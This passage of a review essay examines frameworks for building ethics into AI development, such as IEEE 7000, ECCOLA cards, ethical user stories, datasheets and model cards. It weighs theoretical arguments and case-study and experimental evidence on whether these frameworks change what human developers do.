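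For the hiring model, a story might read, "As a qualified applicant, I want a recruiter to read my application whatever my sex, so that I have a fair chance of getting the job." The acceptance criterion could be the same three-point limit as in the Value Register. But this wording leaves out the feature's downside. Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, in *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, suggest adding two clauses to the usual format, one for the values that the feature promotes and one for those it reduces. The hiring story would then end with a clause accepting that the client's recruiters will spend ten more hours a month reading, and whoever approved the story would also be approving that extra time.

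Zimmermann and colleagues developed their format while adapting IEEE 7000 to agile work. They found that some of the standard's processes, including transparency management, have no direct agile counterpart, so they added an ethical review to the usual meetings. They also built a simple prototype that searches a project's code and documents for signs that the software might harm a value, but the prototype raised its own ethical concerns.

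A team has to rank an ethical user story against everything else in the backlog. The template has a priority field, and whoever sets priorities can leave the hiring story at the bottom until after the launch, though it would still be visible there as unfinished work. Halme and colleagues also point out that user stories alone cannot show whether the finished system is ethical, since that judgement depends on the context and needs its own framework.

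### Datasheets and model cards

Documentation is a more modest approach because it leaves the development process unchanged and adds a written description of its inputs or outputs. Dainow and Brey include datasheets and model cards among the tools developers can use to carry out their tasks.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The people who create a dataset write the datasheet, ideally while they are still creating it, by answering questions in seven groups:

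- *Motivation:* why they created the dataset, and who paid for it.
- *Composition:* what it contains, what is missing, and whether it identifies groups such as age or sex.
- *Collection:* how they obtained the data, and whether the people concerned knew and consented.
- *Preprocessing and labelling:* how they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the raw version.
- *Uses:* what others have used the dataset for, and what nobody should use it for.
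- *Distribution:* who can obtain it, and under what terms.
- *Maintenance:* who will correct errors and answer questions.

Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the answers, because part of the purpose is to make the creators reflect on their choices.

A datasheet for the old job applications would record who had labelled applicants "qualified" and on what basis. It might show that the recruiters had seen each applicant's name and photograph. The engineers would then have a reason to look for a gap between men and women in the labels before training the model, although this would not prove that the recruiters were biased.

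Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed in a 2019 paper, do the same for a trained model. Developers write a short document, usually when they release the model, with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The "factors" are the groups or conditions across which performance might vary. Developers report results separately for each and, where possible, for combinations such as older women. One example card in the paper, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, shows that the model wrongly classed older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

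The model card is the only one of these methods that directly requires the comparison needed in the hiring example. A completed card would show the rates of 75% and 60% side by side, where the client could see them before signing a contract. The team would also have to say under "intended use" whether the model is suitable for rejecting people without anyone reading their applications.

Results for combined groups, such as women over fifty, are harder to interpret because the groups can be small. If a test includes only ten qualified women over fifty, a single application changes their rate by ten percentage points. A model card also provides only part of what transparency of product requires. It describes how well the model works for different groups but does not explain why a particular applicant ranked below the cut-off.

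### Who decides, and who can stop a release

The table compares the methods as their authors describe them. A company can always give any of them more force than its authors did.

| Method | Source of values | Moment of use | Output | Named decision-maker | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics by Design for AI | Six values set in advance | Every phase, from objectives to testing | Requirements, implementation plan, logs, checklist | People whom the organisation makes responsible for ethical governance | Yes, if the organisation follows the advice to let them enforce their decisions |
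| IEEE 7000 | Stakeholders, with additions from law and philosophy | From the first concept onwards | Value Register with testable requirements | The organisation's leaders, who rank the values | Stays with those leaders |
| ECCOLA | Themes from IEEE and EU guidelines | Every sprint | Annotated cards | None; the team chooses the cards | None |
| Ethical user stories | Whichever framework the team adopts | Whenever the team writes or revises requirements | Backlog items with acceptance criteria | None beyond whoever sets the team's priorities | None; a story can stay unfinished after release |
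| Datasheet | Implied by a fixed set of questions | While creating a dataset, and before using it | Description of the dataset | None | None |
| Model card | Implied by a fixed set of headings | Usually at release | Description of the model, with results by group | None | None |

The differences in the last two columns matter most when people disagree. In the original example, three members of the hiring team outvoted an engineer who wanted to postpone the launch. ECCOLA, a user story or a model card would not have given that engineer more authority, though it would have provided better evidence and a better record.

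Dainow and Brey deal with authority most directly, though only in a footnote. They write that an organisation should identify the people responsible for ethical governance and give them "the authority to enforce their decisions". In a small company this could be a senior developer who does the job part time. A large one might have a department, with a representative on the board and compliance officers within the development teams. They add that a system which fails its ethical requirements does not count as successfully completed, even if it does everything else it should.

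But a company that adopts the framework voluntarily can set it aside. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) compares Ethics by Design for AI and IEEE 7000 with the EU's binding AI Act, and concludes that the lack of enforcement may limit what voluntary frameworks can do about large-scale risks. The same problem exists within a team. If the senior developer in charge of ethics reports to the product manager who promised the launch date, the authority in the footnote may have little effect. The company would do better to agree on a rule before a dispute, for example that a gap of more than three points blocks the release unless someone outside the project approves an exception.

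## Theoretical arguments for and against an effect on behaviour

When the first AI ethics guidelines appeared, hardly anyone had studied how they affected development work, so researchers argued from what they knew about professions, workplaces and politics. The critics were mostly addressing lists of principles, and their arguments do not always apply to methods that use steps, cards or documents.

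### Prompts and noticing

The simplest argument for a framework is that developers miss ethical issues that nobody points out to them. Researchers have long studied the ability to notice such issues, known as ethical sensitivity, in nurses, accountants, teachers and other professionals. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, reviewed 108 of these studies and divided ethical sensitivity into recognition (noticing an issue), particularisation (working out the details by looking for information or reflecting) and judgement (deciding what to do). In the hiring example, an engineer recognises an issue on seeing 75% next to 60%, particularises it by finding out who labelled the old applications, and makes a judgement about the launch.

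The argument has four premises:

1. Developers can't deliberately address an issue they haven't noticed.
2. In ordinary work they overlook many issues.
3. A question at the right moment makes them notice more.
4. Once they understand an issue, they often decide differently.

Developers can't deliberately address ethical issues they haven't noticed, so prompts could change their behaviour by pointing out issues they would otherwise miss. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022), despite its criticism of AI ethics, supports the idea that developers miss such issues. It describes them as working in an "a-ethical" space where ethical dilemmas never come up. If that is right, prompts could reveal many issues to them.

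The third premise assumes that a card or a question can change how sensitive people are. Boyd found that researchers had almost always treated sensitivity as a fixed property of individuals, so their studies do little to support this premise. The fourth premise is the weakest because sensitivity is only one of four components in the psychologist James Rest's model of moral development. Motivation is another, and a developer can see an issue and know what would be right but still choose to meet the deadline instead.

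Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) offer a rival account in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, based on interviews with 14 people who work on AI systems for combating human trafficking. They argue that the difficulty starts earlier, because people's professions and institutions shape what they recognise as an ethical problem, even when their commitment is genuine. Many important choices look purely technical, such as which features of escort advertisements to treat as signs of trafficking, though some of those features also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. A team may never apply a card headed "fairness" to a choice it regards as data engineering.

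In an experiment, researchers could give prompts to some developers and not to others. If both groups raised the same issues, the third premise would fail. If the prompted group raised more issues but made the same decisions as the other group, the fourth would fail. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's account would gain support if people from different professions noticed different things after reading the same prompt.

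### Commitment to a required method

Prompts work only if developers use them, and a manager can make them do so. Pekka Abrahamsson's commitment model can be used to predict what happens next. In *Commitment Nets in Software Process Improvement*, Abrahamsson (2002) tried to explain why nearly two-thirds of attempts to improve how companies develop software failed or fell short. He defines commitment as a state of attachment that requires both a concern and matching action. By this definition, someone who claims to care about nature but does nothing for it isn't committed, and recycling is only a sign of possible commitment.

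Commitment can take several forms at once. Developers with affective commitment take part because they see the benefits, and those with continuance commitment because they have already put time in. Normative commitment comes from a sense of obligation, for instance when the project manager expects results. Instrumental commitment depends on rewards. Abrahamsson considers affective commitment the most desirable because it is the most likely to make people do more than they have to.

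Vakkuri and Kemell applied the model to RESOLVEDD. They assume that developers' work concerns drive what they do, so developers will do even a boring task if it serves those concerns. Making an ethical method a project requirement makes it one of these concerns. Developers would then use the method, but out of obligation, and would have no reason to continue once the requirement ends. Vakkuri and Kemell hoped that using the method would also strengthen responsibility, accountability and transparency, and that these would in turn strengthen commitment. They call these links "explorative" because there was little data on them.

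The model is too flexible to make this a firm prediction. Abrahamsson rejects the idea that commitment develops in fixed steps or that managers can control it. Unless someone makes a prediction beforehand, either result fits the model, because a team that drops the method can be said to have had only normative commitment, and one that keeps using it to have developed affective commitment. Abrahamsson also reports that hundreds of studies had failed to establish a direct relationship between commitment and performance. His dissertation, *The role of commitment in software process improvement*, adds that even well-planned efforts can fail when the commitments around them change, as might happen if the manager who introduced the question cards left.

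One reply is that developers may not need lasting motivation. Many review each other's code without enthusiasm because their company requires it, and the reviews still find bugs. A permanent ethics requirement could work the same way, although reluctant developers may do only the minimum.

The best test would be to lift the requirement and watch the same teams on their next project. If most of them stopped using the method, that would support Vakkuri and Kemell's reading. If most kept using it unasked, that would suggest that compulsion can create motivation. If teams skipped steps or invented their notes while the requirement was in force, the prediction that teams will use a required method would be wrong.

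### Records that others can read

A third argument for frameworks doesn't depend on developers' motives. Vakkuri and Kemell treat a record of who decided what as a condition of accountability, since people can't be held accountable for a decision that can't be traced to them. Tracing is particularly difficult in AI, where, Mittelstadt (2019) observes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, a problem can rarely be traced to a single team member or action.

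In the housing example, even a detailed log made nobody accountable unless someone had the standing to question it. A record can change behaviour only if developers also expect such questions and decide more carefully because of them.

Munn replies that transparency needs accountability, and that accountability needs enforcement, such as lawsuits, fines or bans. He gives the example of an external council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects. The council was to include philosophers, engineers and policy experts, but it would have had no power to veto a project, so better records would not have enabled it to stop one.

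A record could even have the opposite effect. The hiring team produced evidence against itself when it wrote down the nine-percentage-point gap it was leaving in place. A company worried about lawsuits might tell its next team to write less.

Researchers could test the accountability argument by comparing teams that keep the same kinds of records, where only some of the teams expect a reviewer who can stop the release. If those teams made more cautious decisions, the result would support the argument. If all the teams decided alike, or if reviewers never opened the records, the records would be useful mainly as a history of past decisions.

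### What medicine has and AI development lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI, and reviewers had noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt thinks this resemblance is false comfort. Principles have influenced medicine because of the conditions around them, he argues, and AI development lacks four of these:

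1. *Common aims and fiduciary duties.* Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have a formal duty to act in their patients' interests. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent of a patient, and their main duties are to shareholders.
2. *Professional history and norms.* Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and has often revised its standards after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their decisions affected people.
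3. *Proven methods to translate principles into practice.* Ethics committees, professional boards and precedents turn medical principles into everyday rules. Researchers have mostly tried methods such as value sensitive design in academic settings, and these methods struggle to show how far a finished product reflects a value.
4. *Robust legal and professional accountability mechanisms.* Patients can sue a negligent doctor, who may also lose the licence to practise. A developer expelled from a professional association can usually carry on working.

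"Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI" (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional history and norms, proven methods for translating principles into practice, and robust legal and professional accountability. Ethics-by-design frameworks try to supply the methods. On Mittelstadt's view, a team that followed IEEE 7000 perfectly would still lack the other three.

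Mittelstadt's best evidence is a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work. It found that merely having a code of ethics had no discernible effect, and that codes made a difference only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. But he offers no data for his claim that doctors face weaker organisational pressures than developers do. Medicine also has all four conditions, so the comparison can't show which of them matter; enforcement might account for most of the effect.

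*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) accepts that principles alone won't guarantee ethical AI, but still bases its method for assessing systems on them. It also notes that the four principles are controversial within medical ethics, which makes medicine a less clear example of their success. Mittelstadt himself says they have not been an unqualified success there.

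Regulation can narrow the differences between AI development and medicine. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and says a principled approach could count as successful if it led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The EU has since adopted its binding AI Act, which narrows the gap in legal accountability for the systems it covers.

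If Mittelstadt is right, the same framework should change developers' behaviour more at a company that makes AI for regulated medical devices than at one that makes it for online advertising. Large, lasting changes in behaviour at a company with no outside supervision would be evidence against his argument.

### Guidelines without enforcement

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they influence decisions in AI development, concluding "No, most often not." He argues that there are only weak means of enforcing ethical guidelines, such as damage to a company's reputation, and borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. Companies develop AI to make money and often value speed above everything else, while developers lack the training and standing to object. Principles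 that would slow development or cost money are therefore overridden.

Hagendorff and Munn cite an experiment in which a professional code of ethics made no difference to developers' stated decisions. Much of Hagendorff's other evidence is goals the field has not met. For example, guidelines call for diversity, yet about 80% of professors at leading universities were men. But an unmet goal doesn't show that guidelines had no effect, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

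Hagendorff also mentions a possible counterexample, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a military project, after its employees protested. He replies that fear for the company's reputation may have played a part. That may be true, but if every ethical decision can be explained as a commercial one, no case could count against the economic explanation. The narrower claim, that developers set principles aside when following them is costly, is easier to test.

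Munn calls AI principles *meaningless*, because a word like "sustainability" can cover almost anything, including the oil industry's use of AI. He calls them *isolated*, because technology companies and computer science degrees largely ignore ethics, and *toothless*, because nobody is penalised for breaking them. He also says that work on principles diverts money and expertise from better uses, but he gives no figures for what has been spent or evidence of where it would otherwise have gone.

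Yet both critics approve of datasheets, which Hagendorff calls a good example of ethical work that is easy to put into practice. Munn also recommends model cards. They mainly criticise abstract principles and voluntary promises, although Munn also doubts that anyone can turn contested values into technical requirements.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren has defended guidelines against Munn. He argues that a broad term such as "fairness" can be useful because no single definition suits every case. Suppose half the applicants in one group are qualified, but only a fifth of those in another. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. If each group has 100 applicants, it selects 50 from the first and 32 from the second. Qualified applicants have the same chance of selection in both groups, but 80% of those selected from the first group are qualified,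 compared with 50% from the second. Unless a model predicts perfectly, it can't equalise both measures when the groups differ in this way. A guideline can require developers to choose a measure and publish their reasons. Lundgren says a guideline can be practical without explaining how to meet a requirement, as long as it makes clear whether developers have met it.

He answers the charge of isolation by saying that some guidelines already require companies to build an ethical culture. This is less convincing, because a company can ignore that requirement as easily as any other. He agrees that guidelines can't enforce themselves and says that enforcement must come from elsewhere. It could come from law, from public commitments that make a company legally liable, or from certification like the CE mark, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU standards. This is a reasonable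 defence of guidelines, but he largely concedes Munn's point about voluntary ones.

*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) calls such criticisms of principles unfair, because principles are often part of a community's effort to bring AI and ethics closer together. This defence works only if one expects less of principles than their critics do.

The most important cases are those where following a framework is expensive. Hagendorff and Munn would be wrong if companies under no outside pressure repeatedly delayed launches or gave up profitable features because of a framework, while compliance only when it cost nothing would support their criticism. Lundgren's position implies that developers should follow specific, checkable requirements more than vague ones, and it would be weaker if they ignored both equally.

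### Guidelines as a substitute for law

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who was a member of the EU's expert group on AI, argues that guidelines may do harm even if developers follow them. He says that companies want to avoid binding rules, and that legislators wait because a lively debate about ethics creates the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem. He calls this "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported his warning to university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

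His evidence comes partly from inside the group. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of its 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether, such as scoring citizens. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and it does not appear in the final text. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on other passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. But industry wasn't behind every cut. Klöver and Fanta report that the group dropped a section on long-term risks after Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave.

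All this is good evidence that companies weakened the guidelines, but it doesn't show that they meant to delay legislation or that they succeeded. The closest thing to evidence of delay is that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines on time.

The usual reply is that non-binding rules can lead to binding ones. The same expert group's next job was to recommend regulation. Lundgren notes that guidelines can lead to technical standards, which can support laws. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) says that principles were playing a fundamental role in EU and US regulation, but it only asserts this. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that attacks on ethics washing have encouraged people to trivialise moral philosophy.

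Metzinger doesn't reject guidelines altogether. In extracts from his article, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the EU text a compromise he isn't proud of, but also the best in the world. He told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe's basic idea of insisting on ethical standards was exactly right. However, soft rules don't automatically become binding. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another ethicist from the expert group complained that the European Commission had ignored its own experts in its 2020 White Paper on AI.

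The guidelines didn't prevent regulation in Europe, since the EU passed the AI Act, but they may have delayed or weakened it. The Act's drafting history could help settle this. Metzinger's charge would gain support if lobbyists had cited voluntary guidelines as a reason to drop binding provisions, and the reply would gain support if legislators had turned the guidelines' requirements into legal duties. Neither finding would show whether a framework improves the decisions of the team that uses it. A framework could improve those decisions and still leave the public worse off if a government took it as a reason not to regulate other developers.

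## Case studies of teams that had to use a framework

In the first half of 2018, five teams of students at the University of Jyväskylä had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method for making ethical decisions, while they designed a product. The researchers behind this trial later developed the ECCOLA question cards and ethical user stories, and tested them with students and companies. Much of the case-study evidence therefore comes from one research group, which was usually evaluating its own methods.

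### The RESOLVEDD trial

Vakkuri and Kemell ran the trial in a bachelor's course in information systems. Teams of four or five had to think up an innovation that was not yet plausible but might be in the near future, then develop a concept and a prototype. They chose a technology from a list that included AI, augmented reality and the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, so some of the products may have contained no AI. The course lasted ten weeks, with eight weekly workshops of five to six hours and a demonstration event at the end.

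The teachers made RESOLVEDD a project requirement. They gave one lecture on using the method and another on reporting the results, handed out step-by-step instructions, and held regular sessions where teams could ask questions. At the final event, each team presented a demo and a poster that set out the ethical issues it had found, its solutions and its reasons. After the course, the researchers interviewed each team as a group and looked for themes that recurred across the five transcripts.

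All five teams were critical of RESOLVEDD. Their priorities were making something useful and feasible, finishing on time and beating the other teams. One team called the method "a burden" that its members remembered only after they had designed something. Another said that the ethics tasks felt artificial because "there was nothing to gain from it". That team also found the method forced because it thought its project raised few ethical issues, though it may have overlooked some.

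The teams talked through the ethical issues first and then used RESOLVEDD to report what they had discussed, which is not how its inventors intended it to be used. One team said it got much more out of these conversations than out of the method's nine steps, and afterwards "just had to select some angle in order to force it into RESOLVEDD".

*Empowered and embedded* (Zuber, Gogoll and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to expect this. It argues that developers can't settle ethical questions with checklists or ready-made answers, and that small teams with flat hierarchies are good places to deliberate. The paper doesn't report a trial, but its argument fits what the students did. It also points out that agile methods favour code over documentation. A team that only talks may therefore leave no record, whereas the unpopular form at least produced one.

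### Five conclusions from the interviews

Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that a compulsory method brings immediate results, but that commitment to it ends when the pressure does. The students used RESOLVEDD because they had to, and no team came to want to continue using it. There is good evidence that they were reluctant, but weaker evidence that they would drop the method. Nobody followed them into another project where they could choose whether to use it, so that prediction rests on what they said.

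The researchers also conclude that following the method step by step records decisions and their justifications but does not make the product transparent. The trial was a weak test of product transparency because the teams worked mainly on concepts and had little or no experience developing AI. But the result would probably have been the same with a working model, since RESOLVEDD has no step on data or algorithms.

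The teams' records may also make the process look more orderly than it was, because they filled in the steps after their discussions. One team doubted that anyone would understand the diagram on its poster.

The conclusion on accountability was that RESOLVEDD does not provide it. When the interviewers asked who would be accountable for the product, some students replied that it was only a concept or prototype. Others shifted responsibility to the end user or couldn't explain how the law would deal with it. One team said that with a real product it would have had to ask who would sue if a thief killed somebody with it. But the university course could hardly test that kind of accountability, because nobody was going to use the products. The teams did have to justify their choices to teachers and an audience, which is a mild form of accountability, but that requirement came from the course and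 not from RESOLVEDD's nine steps.

The fourth conclusion is more favourable. Requiring ethical work led the students to reflect on their own responsibility, and ethics became an acceptable topic in the teams. One team considered the jobs and entire professions that AI might eliminate. Another discussed how people might misuse its product, and decided that it would serve as a vehicle and be registered biometrically to its owner, so that nobody else could use it.

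That lock is the clearest example Vakkuri and Kemell report of an ethical discussion leading to a design decision. The team noticed a problem and added the lock to the concept in response. But vehicle designers usually fit locks for commercial reasons, and collecting biometric data raises its own privacy problem.

Vakkuri and Kemell's last and boldest conclusion is that the "mere presence of an ethical tool" affects how developers consider ethics, creating more responsibility even when they are required to use it.

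### Was it the tool?

The trial doesn't show whether RESOLVEDD increased the students' sense of responsibility, because no team took the course without it and nobody measured this beforehand. Some students might have talked about theft or lost jobs without the framework.

The evidence is also self-reported. Students were telling university researchers how they had met a requirement set by their teachers, which could have led them to exaggerate how much they had reflected. This is probably the least serious of the problems, since the students called the method a burden, which suggests they weren't trying very hard to please.

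A larger problem is that the teams were given more than the tool. They also had lectures, instructions, question sessions and a compulsory poster about ethical issues, which they couldn't make without discussing ethics at least a little. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether another ethical method would have worked just as well. It is equally possible that the teams needed no method, and that telling them to discuss ethics and present the results would have been enough. The teams' preference for conversation suggests this second possibility.

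A better trial would have three groups. The first would take the course as usual, the second would have to discuss ethics and make a poster, and the third would do the same using RESOLVEDD. Comparing the first two would show the effect of requiring the discussion and poster, and comparing the last two would show what RESOLVEDD's nine steps added.

A comparison with five teams per group could detect only a very large effect. Suppose all five RESOLVEDD teams raised a serious ethical issue, but only one of five comparison teams did. If the method made no difference, the chance that all five RESOLVEDD teams would be among the six raising an issue is 1 in 42. If two comparison teams raised one, that chance rises to 1 in 12, which is weak evidence that the method had an effect.

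It is also uncertain how far the results apply to professionals. Vakkuri and Kemell cite research that found only minor differences between students and professionals in software engineering. But the main study they rely on was about judging what affects a project's lead time. It didn't test whether a professional with a client waiting would respond to an ethics requirement as a student does.

They nevertheless suggest that companies could introduce ethical methods from the top down, as many did with agile development, perhaps starting with the product manager. The trial supports this insofar as compulsion got every team to produce the documents, but that does not show that compulsion would also lead to better products.

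### ECCOLA, version by version

Vakkuri and colleagues developed the ECCOLA cards by repeatedly giving people a version to test, collecting notes and comments, and revising the deck.

| Period | Users | What the researchers learned | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019, version 1 | 27 student teams | The cards were too academic and hard to apply | Practical examples, less jargon |
| Early 2019, version 2 | The same teams | Users couldn't see how the cards fitted together | Instruction sheet, numbered cards |
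| Early 2019, version 3 | The same teams | The full process was too heavy | Users could choose cards for each cycle |
| Mid-2019, version 4 | Two members of a blockchain project, with an adapted deck | They used about six cards per cycle | Space for notes, new cards, more context |
| Late 2019, version 5 | Eight researchers at a conference workshop | Themes and examples could be clearer | Colour coding, better examples |
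| 2020, version 6 | Researchers in further workshops, and the first companies | Some wording was open to misunderstanding | Clearer text and layout |
| From 2020, version 7 | Eleven people at three companies | They reported that the cards fitted their agile methods | Testing still under way in 2021 |

The student teams had to devise innovations for autonomous shipping. Their first deck of cards used Essence, a notation for describing software development methods, so they had to make sense of two unfamiliar things at once. Teams could use the cards however they liked. The researchers rated the notes on each card from 0 (nothing) to 2 (at least a full sentence).

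On average, 75% of the teams used a given card on a general or practical subject, but only 53% used a given card on AI ethics principles. Cards on accountability were among the least used. The students thus tended to neglect the subjects they knew least, where a prompt might have helped most.

Users also refused to follow the whole procedure. They were supposed to repeat it in every cycle, but they picked out the cards they wanted, and the researchers eventually made this the official way to use ECCOLA. Vakkuri and colleagues admit that they don't know whether this change is bad for ethics. Most of the revisions made the cards easier to use, but none of the tests could show whether the revisions also made the cards more effective.

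The evidence from companies was thin when the researchers published it in 2021. The three firms were a maritime logistics company with fewer than 30 employees, a data company with fewer than ten, and a multinational consultancy with more than 250. Their staff said in meetings that ECCOLA worked alongside their own methods, but the researchers had not yet held formal interviews or collected any cards with notes. *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) confirms that ECCOLA had not been analysed beyond its own development and validation.

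Vakkuri and colleagues are inconsistent about what their tests prove. They say that without control groups they can't claim ECCOLA increases ethical consideration compared with using no tool, but shortly afterwards they say it can "already be argued" to do so. They support this by citing the RESOLVEDD trial as having found an increase over using no tool, but that trial made no such comparison. They also rely on their finding that companies mostly ignore ethics, which makes an effect plausible but doesn't measure it.

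The researchers had a sensible reason not to question users beforehand, since questions about ethics might have influenced them. A comparison group questioned only afterwards would have avoided this problem.

Tests of other card decks also suggest that the setting matters. *The Moral-IT Deck* (2020) describes a set of cards from outside the Jyväskylä group. Members of a commercial team that tried the cards said they started from what the law allowed the company to do, and that ethics came second. Students don't start there, so their discussions may be a poor guide to those in a company.

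### Trials of ethical user stories

Halme and colleagues developed the format of the ethical user story in three phases, with 689 user stories in all.

The first phase did have a comparison group. In a six-week project for a real company, 15 teams of master's students wrote 298 user stories. Nine teams received four ECCOLA cards, on stakeholders, privacy, security and reliability. The other six received cards that covered writing requirements but did not mention ethics.

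In the ECCOLA teams, 61% of the user stories were mainly about people rather than technology, compared with 31% in the other teams. The ECCOLA stories also scored higher on a standard checklist for well-written user stories (61% against 53%). But they were no more likely to deal with the subjects on the cards. Security, for example, came up in 15% of the stories in both groups, although only the ECCOLA teams had a card about it.

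This is an odd result for a set of prompts. One possible explanation is that the cards made students think about users in general, since usability appeared in 29% of the ECCOLA stories and only 9% of the others. Another is that the ECCOLA students had more agile experience and so were already better at writing user stories. The researchers also assigned whole teams to the two groups, so the sample is effectively 15 teams rather than 298 independent stories.

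It isn't clear that a story about people is an ethical one, either. Halme and colleagues first assumed that it had to be, but by the third phase they had decided that an ethical user story could be purely technical if an ethical concern lay behind it. A story about backups might qualify, for instance, while one about making a button easier to find might not. The 61% is therefore a poor measure of how much the teams considered ethics.

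In the second phase, 27 students from the same course each wrote stories for a hypothetical system, again some with ECCOLA and some without. Evaluators judged 54 of the 137 stories to be ethical, meaning they dealt with something in the ECCOLA cards. Halme and colleagues don't say how many of the 54 came from students who had the cards, which would have been the most useful comparison. They report that a story took 18 minutes to write on average, and that ethical stories seemed to take no longer than others. If that holds in companies, it weakens the objection that ethical work takes too much time, at least when it comes to writing stories.

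The third phase moved to a maritime project with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. The project covered ship turnaround, truck traffic and passenger flow, and included the harbour system whose customer wanted it to be ethical. In three online workshops, 51 people from industry and research used ECCOLA cards to discuss the planned systems and produced 367 notes. Eight Jyväskylä researchers working as developers on the project then turned the notes into 254 ethical user stories.

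This shows that people who know the method well can turn a discussion into requirements, but not that a company's own developers would do so without them. Halme and colleagues stress that the people involved have to want to deal with ethics, and this project had such people from the start.

Halme and colleagues also have implementation data only from the first phase, when teaching staff checked which stories the students had implemented. They report that these included ethical stories. For the later phases, they instead assume that developers are more likely to implement well-written stories.

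### Teams without a framework

The Jyväskylä researchers also interviewed developers and managers on three Finnish healthcare projects that used no ethics method. They chose healthcare because they expected ethics to get more attention there than in other fields. The teams were building prototypes under time pressure and with few resources, but they had real customers and tested their systems in practice.

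None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect the people involved. One was working on a tool that could influence the diagnosis of memory disorders, based on a test patients could take unsupervised. Its developers thought it was enough to make clear that the tool only advised doctors. Developers generally felt responsible for fixing bugs and keeping to the schedule, and several dismissed wider questions, saying they were only making a prototype.

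The students who used RESOLVEDD gave the same excuse when the interviewers asked about accountability. Having a framework seems to have made little difference on this point.

RESOLVEDD's effect on record-keeping is less clear-cut. The healthcare teams already made much of their process transparent by documenting their code, recording important decisions and using version control, which logs who changed what and when. RESOLVEDD's paper trail therefore adds less than it would for teams that kept no records, though it can add the ethical reasons for a decision and the alternatives that the team rejected.

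The two groups differed most in their discussion of ethics. All five RESOLVEDD teams talked about ethical issues during their projects, whereas the healthcare developers mostly seemed to think of possible harms only when the interviewers asked, though they could then name several. This supports the idea that a question can make developers notice an issue, and suggests that the question doesn't have to come from a framework.

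But the two groups differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate RESOLVEDD's effect. The students were inventing futuristic products for a course that required ethical work, while the other group was building healthcare software for customers who hadn't asked for ethical work. The interviews also differed, because only the students had a method to talk about.

These case studies are much better evidence of how people use a framework than of how much it changes the product. A manager who makes a framework compulsory can expect the team to discuss ethics, shorten the procedure to fit its schedule, and perhaps leave the form until last. Apart from the biometric lock and some student user stories, the studies describe hardly any specific design changes, and they don't establish that the framework caused even those.

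## Experiments on what developers notice and say they would do

Unlike most of the case studies, an experiment can compare people who have an ethics tool with similar people who don't. So far researchers have mostly tested single tools or lessons this way, such as a professional code, a datasheet, software that suggests possible harms, or a short course. They measured whether people noticed ethical issues or what people said they would do about them.

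### The ACM code of ethics

The best-known of these experiments tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave a questionnaire of 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They adapted seven scenarios from questions that programmers had posted in an online forum and four from an earlier study of business students.

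Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the backbone of the company's culture was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others that the backbone was strong ethical standards. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy the company's data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

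The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The students don't seem to have simply skipped the code. They were tracked on whether they opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the page about the company, and the result was the same without the two who did neither. The researchers did not track this for the professionals.

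This is the experiment that Hagendorff and Munn cite in their criticism of guidelines. NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), overstates the results in its headline. Murphy-Hill's statement in the same release that the team was "unable to find any effect" is more accurate.

One reason for caution is that the control group had also just read that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal. Both could have made people more careful by about the same amount. Testing this would have required a third group that read nothing about ethics.

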